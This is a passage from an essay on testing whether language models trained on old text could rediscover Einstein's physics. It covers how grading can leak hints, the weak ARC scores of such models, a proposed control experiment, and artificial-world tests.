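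Hints can also enter through the grading. If a model writes 1,000 theories and a physicist picks the one that resembles Einstein's, the physicist has made part of the discovery. The model should have to choose its best theory before anyone marks it. Any training that rewards answers for being closer to modern physics would also give away the answer, much as Clever Hans's questioner did by raising his head.

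A failure would be hard to interpret at present. On the harder part of ARC, the school science benchmark, TypewriterLM scores 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, where guessing would give about 25%. Models this weak might not understand general relativity even if their training text had covered it. Researchers could check by training an otherwise identical model on the same text plus later physics. If that model couldn't explain the theory either, the original model's failure would be weak evidence about its capacity for discovery.

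*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also suggests testing models in artificial worlds whose hidden laws they have to discover. Nobody could have published those laws before the test, so researchers could use the strongest current models without cleaning a century of text. But a model that knows it is taking such a test also knows something Einstein didn't know in 1911, which is that there is a law to find and that it is probably fairly simple.
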